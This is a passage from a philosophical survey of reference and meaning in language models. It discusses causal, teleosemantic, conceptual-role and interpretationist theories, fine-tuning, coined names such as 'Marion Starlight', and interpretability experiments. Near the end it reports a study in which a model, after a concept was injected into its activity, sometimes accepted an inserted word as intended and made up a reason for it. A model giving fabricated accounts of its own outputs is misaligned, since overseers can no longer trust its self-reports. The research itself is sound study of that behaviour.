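Green rejects the claim that models use words "in just the same way" as people. A model represents words as vectors, which people may not do. People can also look at a beach ball and call it red, or apologise for something. Koch replies in a later paper, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that he meant only that models continue the same practices of using names, by whatever mechanism. Someone who could never apologise could still refer to Obama. This reply seems sufficient.

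Another of Green's examples is more troublesome for Koch. A woman has used "Barack Obama" several times in conversation, and when asked, she says she didn't intend to refer to anyone. She also didn't intend to change the name's reference, so she meets Koch's condition for later uses, but we would doubt that she was talking about Obama. Koch can reply that his theory is about what the name refers to, not what the speaker refers to. The sound engineer who reads out a Polish sentence to test a microphone isn't talking about anything either, but the words on her card still have their meanings.

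Koch needs to say more about what the design preserves. Training a model to predict the next unit of text makes its outputs resemble human writing. But two texts can be identical and still be about different things, as matching texts about "water" from Earth and Twin Earth would be. So resemblance doesn't preserve reference. A causal connection might, if the model outputs "Peano" because people used that name for Peano. The design would then matter because it makes the outputs depend on human usage.

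### Grammar without history

Green thinks there is an easier way to show that a model's words have their ordinary meanings, and that it works for "every" and "if" as well as for names. He adapts J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which for Green means producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Suppose Green says "Mbwa anabweka", knowing that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb but not that it means that the dog barks. He has still said something true or false, and someone else could report it by quoting him. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words, according to Green, because grammar would not have influenced the pattern. Since models have considerable grammatical competence, he concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their standard meanings.

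Koch objects that phatic acts themselves require intentions. Austin wrote that the speaker utters words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that she intends them to belong to it. He supports this with Indrek Reiland's example of an English speaker whose cough sounds exactly like "go". She hasn't performed a phatic act, and Reiland says this is because she lacked the right intentions.

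The cough doesn't show that intentions are necessary. It came from an irritation in her throat and had nothing to do with the word "go", so someone who thinks a word must come from the speaker's vocabulary, whether or not she intends it, will also exclude the cough. The quiz contestant who says "rats" when she means to say "cats" is a better test, because "rats" does come from her vocabulary and counts as a word even though she didn't intend to use it.

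Koch's other example is more damaging to Green's account. He imagines making up a name at random, "Buguhajorishka", and using it in a grammatical sentence. A person happens to have that name, but Koch has never heard of her and nothing connects her to his use of it. He clearly hasn't referred to her, though Green's account seems to imply that he has. If Koch had once read her name in a newspaper and half remembered it, he might well have been referring to her. The word's history can explain this difference, but sensitivity to grammar can't, because it is the same in both versions.

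Green's account therefore needs a condition about history like Koch's. But Koch's account also benefits from Green's condition, because a list of words with the right histories isn't yet a sentence. For "Peano taught Gödel" to mean that Peano did the teaching, something has to make "Peano" the subject. If models are sensitive to grammatical structure, that sensitivity could be what gives their new sentences the meaning they would have in a person's writing.

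### Dominant sources and shared names

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a more radical approach in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a book about AI systems in general that appeared before ChatGPT. They also argue that the outputs of such systems can refer, but they think existing theories of reference have "crippling anthropocentric biases" (quoted by Mandelkern and Linzen). Kripke and Evans, for example, appeal to features of human speakers that other systems might lack. Cappelen and Dever remove what is peculiar to humans from a theory and see whether the more general pattern that remains also fits machines, a method they call anthropocentric abstraction.

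Before Evans distinguished producers from consumers, he suggested that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. Most of what Europeans came to believe about "Madagascar" came from the island, so the name came to refer to the island. Evans was thinking of beliefs, but Koch suggests that in a language model the relevant information could be data about which words tend to occur near the name. The name would then refer to the dominant source of what the people who wrote the training text associated with it.

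Cappelen and Dever combine this with Timothy Williamson's principle that the best interpretation of a speaker is the one on which she knows the most. Luke's case shows why the principle favours knowledge over true belief. If we interpreted his "Peano" as referring to Gödel, his belief about the proof would be true, but he wouldn't know it, because he got it from an article that credited the wrong man. That interpretation would give Luke more true beliefs about logic but no more knowledge, so the principle gives us no reason to prefer it.

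It is less clear how to apply the principle to a model. If a model has no beliefs, it knows nothing on any interpretation, so the principle can't favour one interpretation over another. Cappelen and Dever would need either to show that models have knowledge or to replace knowledge with something less human, such as reliably carrying information. The second option fits their method, but a model's words carry information about many things besides their referents. The output "Peano", for example, carries information about how often people write about the history of logic.

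Shared names are a difficulty for any theory that relies on the dominant source. "Muhammad" is the name of the prophet and of millions of other men. Suppose that most of the text in which a model encountered the name was about the prophet, and that the model drafts a letter for a user to send to her colleague Muhammad. If the dominant source of everything associated with that string of letters determines its reference, then the name in the letter refers to the prophet, even though nobody would read it that way.

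People avoid the problem because they usually keep what they know about each Muhammad separate. A model may do something similar, since the vector for a word changes with its context, but only experiments could show whether those vectors separate one bearer of a name from another. The letter is a simpler case because, as Koch notes, a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message and inherit her reference. The user was referring to her colleague, and the name is in the draft because she put it in her request. So we should ask where this use of the name came from, not which man contributed most to the statistics for the string.

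Green considers a similar case, in which a model has learned "Aristotle" from texts about the philosopher and texts about the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. In an answer about the four causes, the name will refer to the philosopher, and in an answer about Jackie Onassis, it will probably refer to her husband. Green accepts that sometimes there will be no fact about which man the name refers to. That seems tolerable, because people sometimes use words ambiguously without noticing. If a model outputs "Aristotle was Greek" with no context, the sentence is true of both men.

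### Consumers and the functions of words

Grindrod thinks we should apply theories of linguistic content to language models, because those theories were made to explain whether something is meaningful language. Philosophers have often asked instead whether a model's internal states satisfy the conditions for mental content, and Grindrod doubts that a system that has learned only to predict text could satisfy them. Using a word may require less of a speaker than perceiving a tree requires of a perceiver, because the speaker relies on a linguistic system that already exists. Grindrod argues that models use language meaningfully according to two theories of linguistic content, Evans's and Millikan's.

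On the first, models are consumers of names but can't be producers. They are then in the same position with "Peano" as almost everyone alive. This also supports Koch's claim that a model continues the existing use of a name, because on Evans's account only producers can change what a name refers to. If a model repeatedly credited Peano with Gödel's proof, it would be repeating a falsehood about Peano, as Luke does, and "Peano" wouldn't become a name for Gödel. The model has no dealings with Gödel that could attach the name to him. (A system that controlled a camera and kept records of what it filmed would be a harder case.)

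But Evans's consumers were people, and presumably knew they were joining a practice others had begun. Someone who thinks a speaker must intend to take part in a practice can raise the same objection against Grindrod as against Mandelkern and Linzen.

Millikan's theory is better able to avoid this objection. Her notion of a proper function applies first to biological organs. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function. Words have functions for a similar reason. People have gone on reproducing "Peano" because it helped them exchange information about Peano, so that is its function. A new token gets the function by being a copy of earlier ones, even if the person who utters it has some other purpose or the hearer doesn't understand. If the word in a model's output is also a copy in this sense,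 it has the function too, whatever the model does or doesn't intend.

This may seem to make meaning too easy to get. A parrot that has learned to squawk "Peano" has also copied the word from people, yet Grindrod starts by assuming that a parrot trained to reproduce a sentence hasn't used it meaningfully. One could accept that the parrot has produced a token of the name without using it to say anything, as the sound engineer does with her Polish sentence. But the parrot's owner probably keeps teaching it words because the noise amuses him, whereas people keep using chatbots partly because sentences about Peano in their outputs can tell readers something about Peano. The word therefore stays useful in the way that explains why people have it. To that extent, there is more reason to think that "Peano" keeps its function when a chatbot produces it than when a parrot does.

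### Photocopies and new sentences

A photocopy of a letter about Peano is still about Peano, even though the photocopier has no intentions. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, starts from this comparison. It calls the copy's meaning derived, and contrasts it with the basic meaning of words produced by someone with beliefs, desires and intentions. Grindrod observes that Lederman and Mahowald simply stipulate that only such agents produce basic meaning, and wants to know whether a system without these states could use words meaningfully in its own right. Derived meaning seems to be enough for us to call an output false, since if the original letter was wrong about where Peano taught, the photocopy is wrong too.

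The obvious difference is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. A very small program can do this too. Suppose it learns from two sentences, "Peano worked in Turin" and "Gödel worked in Vienna", by counting which word follows which. It starts with "Peano" or "Gödel", each with probability 1/2. "Worked" and "in" always come next, followed by "Turin" or "Vienna", each with probability 1/2. The probability of "Peano worked in Vienna" is therefore 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4, although the sentence isn't in the text. "Gödel worked in Turin" is also new and has the same probability, so on average half of the sentences the program produces are new, and these are false if they mean anything.

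Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of the original, but new sentences create a dilemma for anyone who wants to extend this to language models. If the program only copies, then a new sentence such as "Peano worked in Vienna" has no derived meaning, because there is no original that it copies. If the program does more than copy, we need to explain what gives the sentence its meaning, and it can't be the program's intentions if it has none.

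Lederman and Mahowald defend the idea that new text can inherit its meaning from old text. In the small program, each word is a copy even though the sentence isn't. Someone could make the same sentence by cutting up photocopies of the two originals and gluing the words together, and "Peano" would still refer to Peano. But if a machine drew single letters at random and happened to spell "Peano", the name would have no more connection with the man than the ants' marks do. According to Mandelkern and Linzen's summary, Lederman and Mahowald hold that a model's words refer because the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. If people had written gibberish, the model would output gibberish, whereas the output of the machine drawing random letters doesn't depend on what people wrote.

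Hattiangadi and Schoubye test the idea of inheritance with an imaginary language, English*, in which the same strings have different meanings. For example, English* could swap the referents of "Peano" and "Gödel" and adjust the predicates to compensate. Truthful speakers of English* would write exactly what English speakers write. The small program would count the same words in the same order, and a large model would end up with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, despite the change in meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this as a reason to deny that the model passes on the meaning of the text. Grindrod makes a related observation that a model could learn to continue texts very well in an elaborate artificial language whose expressions mean nothing.

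The test shows that the meaning of the text isn't stored in the weights, but a photocopier fails it too. A letter in English* and a letter in English can have the same ink in the same places, and the photocopier will copy both in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that each copy keeps the meaning of its original, so they can't also hold that a process preserves meaning only if a change of meaning would affect it. Putnam's speaker and his double on Twin Earth would also fail the test, since the difference in what "water" means makes no difference to what goes on in their heads.

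Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a photocopier preserves a letter's meaning by preserving its whole form, whereas a model breaks the form up and makes something new. On this view, the model can't preserve meaning in the same way, and perhaps only sensitivity to meaning could replace what it has lost. This is a better argument, but some of the form survives. The model outputs whole words that people have used, and it arranges them largely according to the grammar those people follow. Ian Tenney and colleagues, whose work Grindrod cites, trained classifiers on the vectors of BERT, an early language model, and could use them to identify parts of speech and expressions that refer to the same thing. If the words keep their meanings and the grammar combines them in the usual way, "Peano worked in Vienna" means that Peano worked in Vienna when the model learned from English text, and something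 else when it learned from English* text.

This leaves open what a sentence means when its words and grammar don't settle it. A photocopy of the sentence about Sita and Maya inherits the answer to who was wearing the glasses, because the original writer had one of them in mind. A new sentence of the same kind that a model produces has no original writer, so the answer would have to come from the conversation or the model's own states, or there may be no answer.

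Inheritance also needn't depend on copying. On the causal explanation of speaker's reference that Pepp describes, a woman who mistakes Jones for Smith is referring to Jones because the sight of him led to her remark. One could extend this to a model's answer to a question about Peano. He is the source of much of what people wrote about him, and that writing shaped the model during training, so he is part of what led to the answer. This would work equally well if the answer called him "the Turin mathematician" and never used his name. But the engineers who built the model also helped bring about the answer, and it isn't about them. An account of this kind must explain why the answer is about Peano and not the engineers, without appealing to what the model had in mind.

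Nor can inheritance explain names that models coin for themselves, because such a name has no earlier use from which to take its reference.

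## Whether language models have intentional states of their own

Lederman and Mahowald used a guessing game to get GPT-4 to coin a name. They asked it to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet in favour of the third estate, took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think that the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre, and that nobody had used it for him before.

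If a person had written this, we would say that the name refers to Robespierre because she had him in mind. Her description wouldn't be enough to pick him out, because Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with him, and the pamphlet sounds more like one by Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived until 1836. So it matters whether anything inside GPT-4 was about Robespierre in particular.

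A state inside a model could have content without being a belief or an intention. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and many philosophers say they represent edges, but few would say the cells have beliefs about them. Showing that some of a model's states have content therefore wouldn't show that any of them functions as a belief, a desire or an intention.

### Information

Causal-informational theories start from the way smoke indicates fire. Fred Dretske gave an exact definition in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal *r* carries the information that *p*, for someone with background knowledge *k*, if and only if

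P(*p* | *r*, *k*) = 1, but P(*p* | *k*) < 1.

Content can't simply be information in this sense, because a signal that makes *p* certain can't be wrong, whereas beliefs often are. Dretske suggested that a state gets its content from the information it carries while someone is learning to use it. If, during this period, a child's state carries the information that a dog is present, it can later misrepresent a fox as a dog. Jerry Fodor objected that a fox seen during the learning period would also have triggered the state, so the state would have carried only the information that a dog or a fox was present.

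Other causes are even less suitable as contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a blow to the head might make someone think of dogs, though the thought isn't about blows to the head. Fodor proposed that foxes and blows cause dog-thoughts only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing them, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause them if foxes didn't.

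A model that has learned only from text has no direct causal contact with dogs or with Robespierre. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that indirect contact is enough. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have read or heard about it. People's dealings with the world also affect how they arrange words. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, the order of the verbs matches the order of the events. A model trained on such text is one more link in a chain through which people pass on information.

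Suppose a state in GPT-4 becomes active whenever the text concerns Robespierre. Fodor's condition seems to make this state about the name instead of the man, because its connection with the man depends on its connection with the text, but not the reverse. If people had always used "Robespierre" for some other revolutionary, the state would still have responded to the name. But if the state had stopped responding to text, nothing about Robespierre could have affected it.

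The same reasoning would imply that a student who knows Robespierre only from books thinks only about words. Fodor could reply that very different phrases make her think of him, including "the Incorruptible" and "the lawyer from Arras who led the Jacobins", and that Robespierre himself is what they have in common. He could say the same of a model if one of its states responds to all these phrases. That state would be a better candidate for being about Robespierre than one that responds only to his surname. But information alone doesn't rule out that the state is about texts of a certain kind instead.

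### The vector grounding problem

Teleosemantic theories add a history of selection. On these theories, cells in the visual cortex represent edges because we have those cells as a result of their helping our ancestors by responding to edges. Detecting edges is therefore their proper function, in Millikan's sense. In the Kanizsa triangle, an optical illusion, people see the sides of a triangle where nothing is drawn. Some of these cells respond as if an edge were there, and so misrepresent one. Teleosemantic theories can explain this error because something can have a function and fail to perform it.

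Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about older AI systems, which manipulated symbols according to rules. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Language models calculate with vectors, but vectors related only to other vectors seem to raise the same problem, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call the vector grounding problem.

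"Grounding" here means a connection that gives a representation its meaning, not the non-causal relation that metaphysicians discuss. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding in this sense.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and the movement of kicking |
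| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What one speaker understands and what another does | Two people checking that they mean the same dog |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | A patient's symptoms and a medical database |

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) reports an argument that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem. According to this argument, the four other kinds either link representations to one another, assume the content they were supposed to explain, or postpone the question. For example, a concept of football may be linked to a mental image of a pitch, but that leaves open what makes the image represent a pitch. The same question arises for the entries in a database. Speakers who work out together which dog they are discussing must already be able to represent dogs.

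The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal-informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In SayCan, a robot that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate system carries them out. Nobody retrains the language model when the robot succeeds or fails, so the body gives the model's states no new functions.

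### What training selects for

The training that follows next-word prediction provides Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument that models meet the second condition. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Suppose the question is when Robespierre died, and the judges prefer "1794" to "1799". One common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to lower

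−log σ(β[log(*p*₁/*q*₁) − log(*p*₂/*q*₂)]).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this training. The function σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. If β is 1 and the model started by giving both answers a probability of 0.4, the loss starts at −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Raising the preferred answer's probability to 0.5 and cutting the other's to 0.2 lowers the loss to about 0.34.

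Internal states that help the model produce "1794" will tend to survive this process. The judges preferred that answer because it was true, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. The states can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong.

But the year of Robespierre's death doesn't appear in the formula. It affects training only through the judges, and if they had all believed that he died in 1799, the same procedure would have favoured "1799". So one could say that the states have the function of tracking what judges believe. The same difficulty arose over whether Karen Neander's toad detects food or just small moving things. If the judges look up the answers, the truth does more to explain their choices, and the case for a function involving Robespierre is stronger. A child's teacher can be wrong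 too, but the child also tests some beliefs, such as those about steps and hot stoves, directly against the world.

Some training depends less on judges. Developers also reward models for writing code that passes a set of tests, and the result depends on what the code does when a computer runs it. A state selected in this way could have the function of tracking what a piece of code does. This covers only a narrow part of the world, so the argument doesn't extend to states about things like the French Revolution.

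Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate matters, since even very simple animals have states with content. This reply is fair, but Lederman and Mahowald raise a related difficulty about coined names. They expect that a model without this fine-tuning could also play the guessing game well enough for there to be an equally good case that its "Marion Starlight" refers. If so, fine-tuning can't be what gives the name its reference.

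Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. In a board game, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, which allows the same next moves. A model that tracks the position can learn those moves once instead of relearning them for each sequence. Both authors think this is most likely in restricted domains with fixed rules, and much less clear for ordinary conversation.

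Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose randomly chosen weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. On their teleosemantic view, its states have no content, because nothing selected them for anything. Yet any measurement of the two models would give the same results. So if teleosemantics is correct, examining a model's weights and vectors cannot by itself establish that its states have content. One also needs to know how the model came to have those states.

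Millikan explains how something new can have a function even on a theory that bases functions on past selection. A chameleon may take on a pattern of colours that no chameleon has ever had, and the pattern still has the function of matching what the animal is sitting on, because the colour-changing mechanism was selected for producing such matches. No process can have selected the coined name "Marion Starlight" for referring to Robespierre, but training might select a mechanism that keeps track of which person a name stands for in a particular text. A new name could then get its function from that mechanism. This would make "Marion Starlight" refer to Robespierre only if the mechanism had linked the name to a state that was already about him.

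### How much teleosemantics delivers

According to Cojocariu, the vector grounding problem remains unsolved because the two conditions only describe grounding in other terms. That criticism seems too quick, since the conditions allow for error and mere correlation doesn't. It is more persuasive if it means that the conditions leave the exact content open. A contributor to *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosophy blog discussion, observes that the proposed causal and functional relations connect mental states with cows, but equally with temporal stages of cows and with undetached cow parts. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries as misguided if a theory of content is supposed to help scientists explain behaviour. It may make no difference to a neuroscientist whether a cell represents edges or stages of edges, but a theory of reference should distinguish Robespierre from Saint-Just,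 because the difference matters to someone guessing which of them "Marion Starlight" stands for.

Another complaint is that the conditions are too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary for the Brains Blog, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the internal states of an industrial controller so that they guide successful behaviour. A controller that keeps a boiler at 60°C has a state that varies with the temperature and has the function of doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that this state has content, because they explicitly deny that having states with content amounts to having a mind. So even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a model has beliefs or intentions.

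Millikan's theory suggests that an intention must also have the function of helping to bring about what it represents, whereas a belief-like state has the function of matching how things are. Suppose a state in GPT-4 represented Robespierre as the bearer of the new name, and training had selected such states because they made later uses of a name fit what the states represented. The state would then have something of both functions, and on this theory it would be at least a primitive relative of an intention.

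### Conceptual roles

According to conceptual-role theories, the content of a state depends on how it functions in reasoning, and so on its connections with other states rather than with the world. Anyone with the concept of a bachelor, for example, is disposed to infer that a bachelor is unmarried. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. As Lederman and Mahowald summarise their view, meanings consist of relationships among concepts, and because models represent rich relations of inference and similarity, they can use words meaningfully without having perceived what the words refer to.

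Models have states with complicated relations to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence from William Merrill and colleagues that a model can learn from the statistics of text which sentences entail which others. For a conceptual-role theorist, this learning could produce content directly, not just evidence about the world from which content might come.

Logical words are where the theory works best. Two rules seem to exhaust what "and" means:

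- from *A* and *B* taken separately, infer "*A* and *B*";
- from "*A* and *B*", infer *A*, and likewise infer *B*.

But an electrical gate fits these rules too. An AND gate produces a high voltage when both of its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. If we read a high voltage as "true", the gate behaves as the rules for "and" require. Few people would say that the gate means anything by its output. Even if it did, its behaviour wouldn't determine what it meant, because the same gate computes "or" if we read a low voltage as "true" instead.

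| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is true | If low is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | True, true → true | False, false → false |
| High | Low | Low | True, false → false | False, true → true |
| Low | High | Low | False, true → false | True, false → true |
| Low | Low | Low | False, false → false | True, true → true |

A conceptual-role theorist can reply that the gate isn't reasoning, since nothing else in it uses the output as a reason for anything. A model processes "and" together with "or", "not" and thousands of other words, so a reading that swaps "and" with "or" must fit all of those too. This makes the model a better candidate than the gate. But the permutation of Peano, Gödel and Turin shows that a reinterpretation can change what all the names and predicates stand for without changing any inference. And if the theorist insists that only transitions between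 beliefs count as reasoning, we need another theory to decide whether the model has beliefs.

The theory is therefore most useful for words like "and", "if" and "every", which causal theories explain badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves allow that relations between representations might be enough for logical words. Such relations can't fully explain the meaning of "water", because the word has the same role in the reasoning of Putnam's speaker and his double on Twin Earth. Some philosophers respond by combining the two kinds of theory, so that a word's causal history determines what it refers to and its role in reasoning determines how the speaker thinks of it.

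In GPT-4's answer, "Marion Starlight" has much the same role as "Robespierre". A model that has linked the two names should name Robespierre's friends when asked about Marion Starlight's friends. But Kripke's objection to descriptions applies to roles too. If a name's role alone determined its content, a wrong detail about a pamphlet could make "Marion Starlight" partly about Sieyès.

### What copying cannot explain

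Lederman and Mahowald use the name "Marion Starlight" to test what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses and have no attitudes of their own. On this view, a model's words must get their reference from people's earlier use of words. A model can't get the reference of a new name by copying, because nobody has used the name before. They call this the novel reference problem.

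Lederman and Mahowald also describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and then describes the picture using those names. Robespierre had other names in the training text, but the picture didn't exist until the model produced it. They assumed that models could do this reliably, without testing it, to see what would follow. They based the case of Marion Starlight on one answer from GPT-4.

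A defender of bibliotechnism could try to trace the reference to other human intentions. The developers might have intended any name the model produced in such cases to refer, much as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to indicate a temperature, even one that nobody has thought about. Lederman and Mahowald reply that one team could build a model to estimate the probabilities of sentences while another built the same model as a chatbot. They find it odd that, on this view, only the second team's model would produce names that refer.

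The person who sets the guessing game might intend the new name to refer to whoever best fits the description. But Lederman and Mahowald imagine a machine that generates prompts at random and happens to produce the game's instructions. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, even though no person has that intention. This judgement is less secure than they suggest, because someone who denies that models have intentions could reasonably say that the name refers to nobody without a user.

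Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader's intentions the most promising option for bibliotechnism. They worry that a reader would understand a sentence equally well whether a person wrote it or the wind blew it into the sand, although only the person's sentence has a meaning. A theory based on readers has to explain this difference without appealing to the attitudes of whoever produced the sentence.

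### The best interpretation

The novel reference problem would have a simpler solution if GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationism provides a reason to say that it did. Roughly, this view holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them, and that it is rational, explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald require the explanation to be sufficiently simple and to predict what the system would do in a wide range of circumstances. This test gives us no reason to say that a falling apple wants to reach the ground, because gravity explains the fall at least as simply and predicts more. But it does give us reason to say that a woman buying coffee wants coffee, because that explanation is vastly simpler than one in terms of her cells and predicts almost as well what she would do if the café were closed.

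If we suppose that GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can explain why its statements fit him and predict how it would answer further questions. Explaining this in terms of billions of weights would be far less convenient. So, on interpretationism, the behaviour is evidence that GPT-4 has the intention. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have attitudes, though they don't claim to have proved interpretationism.

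The size of the increase depends on one's credence in interpretationism. Suppose a philosopher gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. Assuming it is true, the guessing game raises her probability that the model has attitudes from 0.5 to 0.8. Assuming it is false, her probability stays at 0.1. Her overall probability rises from 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22 to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The argument gives her reason to change her mind a little, but most of the disagreement is still about interpretationism itself.

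Interpretationists also disagree about what else a system needs. Dennett's version requires the least, only a pattern in behaviour that attributing attitudes helps us predict. Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour, so on his version what happens inside the model also matters. Davidson thought we find out what a speaker's simplest beliefs are about by looking for their causes in surroundings we share with the speaker. An interpreter and a speaker can both see an approaching tram, but a chatbot that receives only text shares no such surroundings with its user.

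Even on Dennett's version, one successful answer is weak evidence, because the hypothesis about GPT-4's intention makes predictions that Lederman and Mahowald didn't check. *Role play with large language models* (Murray Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that plays twenty questions. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits everything it has said so far, because it had never settled on one.

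Someone could test "Marion Starlight" in the same way. If GPT-4 produced the revelation a hundred times from the same conversation and named Robespierre 98 times, that would strongly support the hypothesis that it had Robespierre in mind. If it named Robespierre 40 times, Saint-Just 35 times and Couthon 25 times, the best interpretation would be that it had no particular man in mind and was producing a description that several men fit.

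Many recent models produce a passage of reasoning before they answer, which could change the result. If the passage contains "I'll pick Robespierre and call him Marion Starlight", the choice is fixed in the text, and every later answer can depend on it. The passage also resembles a naming ceremony, with "Robespierre" inheriting its reference from other people's use of the name. But producing this sentence names someone only if something makes it more than a string of words, so the question of whether the model has intentions also applies to the reasoning.

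Interpretationists also need to say what has the attitudes. A chatbot can answer as a Jacobin in one conversation and as a royalist in the next, and the best explanation of each conversation may assign beliefs to the character rather than to the model that produces both characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar question about systems that combine a language model with memory and other software. The content could belong to the model, to one part of the system, or to a process that involves all of it. On a theory that assigns attitudes wherever they explain behaviour, more than one of these candidates could have them.

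Cappelen and Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that sophisticated chatbots have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT answered a question or made a suggestion, and combine these with general connections between mental capacities. Answering a question normally requires knowing something, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intention. They don't rely on interpretationism or any other theory of what beliefs are.

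The argument is weakest at its first step, the claim that "ChatGPT answered the question" is literally true in the sense in which it is true of a person. If that is right, the rest follows quite easily. But we also say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum, and nobody infers that it has beliefs about numbers. Cappelen and Dever argue that the descriptions of chatbots aren't metaphors or loose talk. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that answering, in the sense that applies to chatbots, requires knowledge. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein were more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argued that models do well on the criteria of several theories of representation, but that the evidence was inconclusive about whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires involve.

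### Decoding, intervening and representing

Interpretability researchers study what the vectors inside a model do. Their results bear on all of these theories, provided that we distinguish three claims: that a researcher can read some fact off a state, that changing the state changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and that the state represents the fact. Experiments can establish the first two, but the third depends on a theory of content.

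Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello from 20 million randomly generated games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without a board or any rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained classifiers, called probes, to guess from the model's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes of an untrained network.

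A probe's ability to decode the board from the vectors doesn't show that Othello-GPT uses this information to make its predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the model encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they changed a vector so that it encoded a piece as "mine" instead of "yours", the model's predictions changed to moves that fitted the altered board. The encoding therefore affects the model's predictions in the way that a representation of the board would.

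In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second in "rabbit". Before the model wrote any of the second line, the researchers found active features (patterns in its internal activity) that corresponded to "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed.

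Here the model has a state that corresponds to a word several words before it produces that word, and the state affects the words in between. This is more like a plan than anything in Othello-GPT. But the method has serious limits. The researchers studied the model partly through a simplified replacement for some of its components, and reported satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. We can't infer from their successful examples how often models plan in this way.

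Another experiment concerns intentions more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put an irrelevant word into a model's answer as if the model had produced it, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting, and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activity at an earlier point in the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

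The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on its earlier internal states, not only on whether the word suits the text. This does not show that the added pattern was an intention, because it had no part in producing "bread", which Lindsey had inserted himself. The effect was also unreliable in related tests, where Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named a concept added to its activity only about 20% of the time.

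The theories of content differ about what such findings contribute.

| Theory | If a probe can decode the state | If changing the state changes behaviour | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-informational | The state carries information, which is the basis of content | The system uses the information | A reason why the state is about a thing and not about text |
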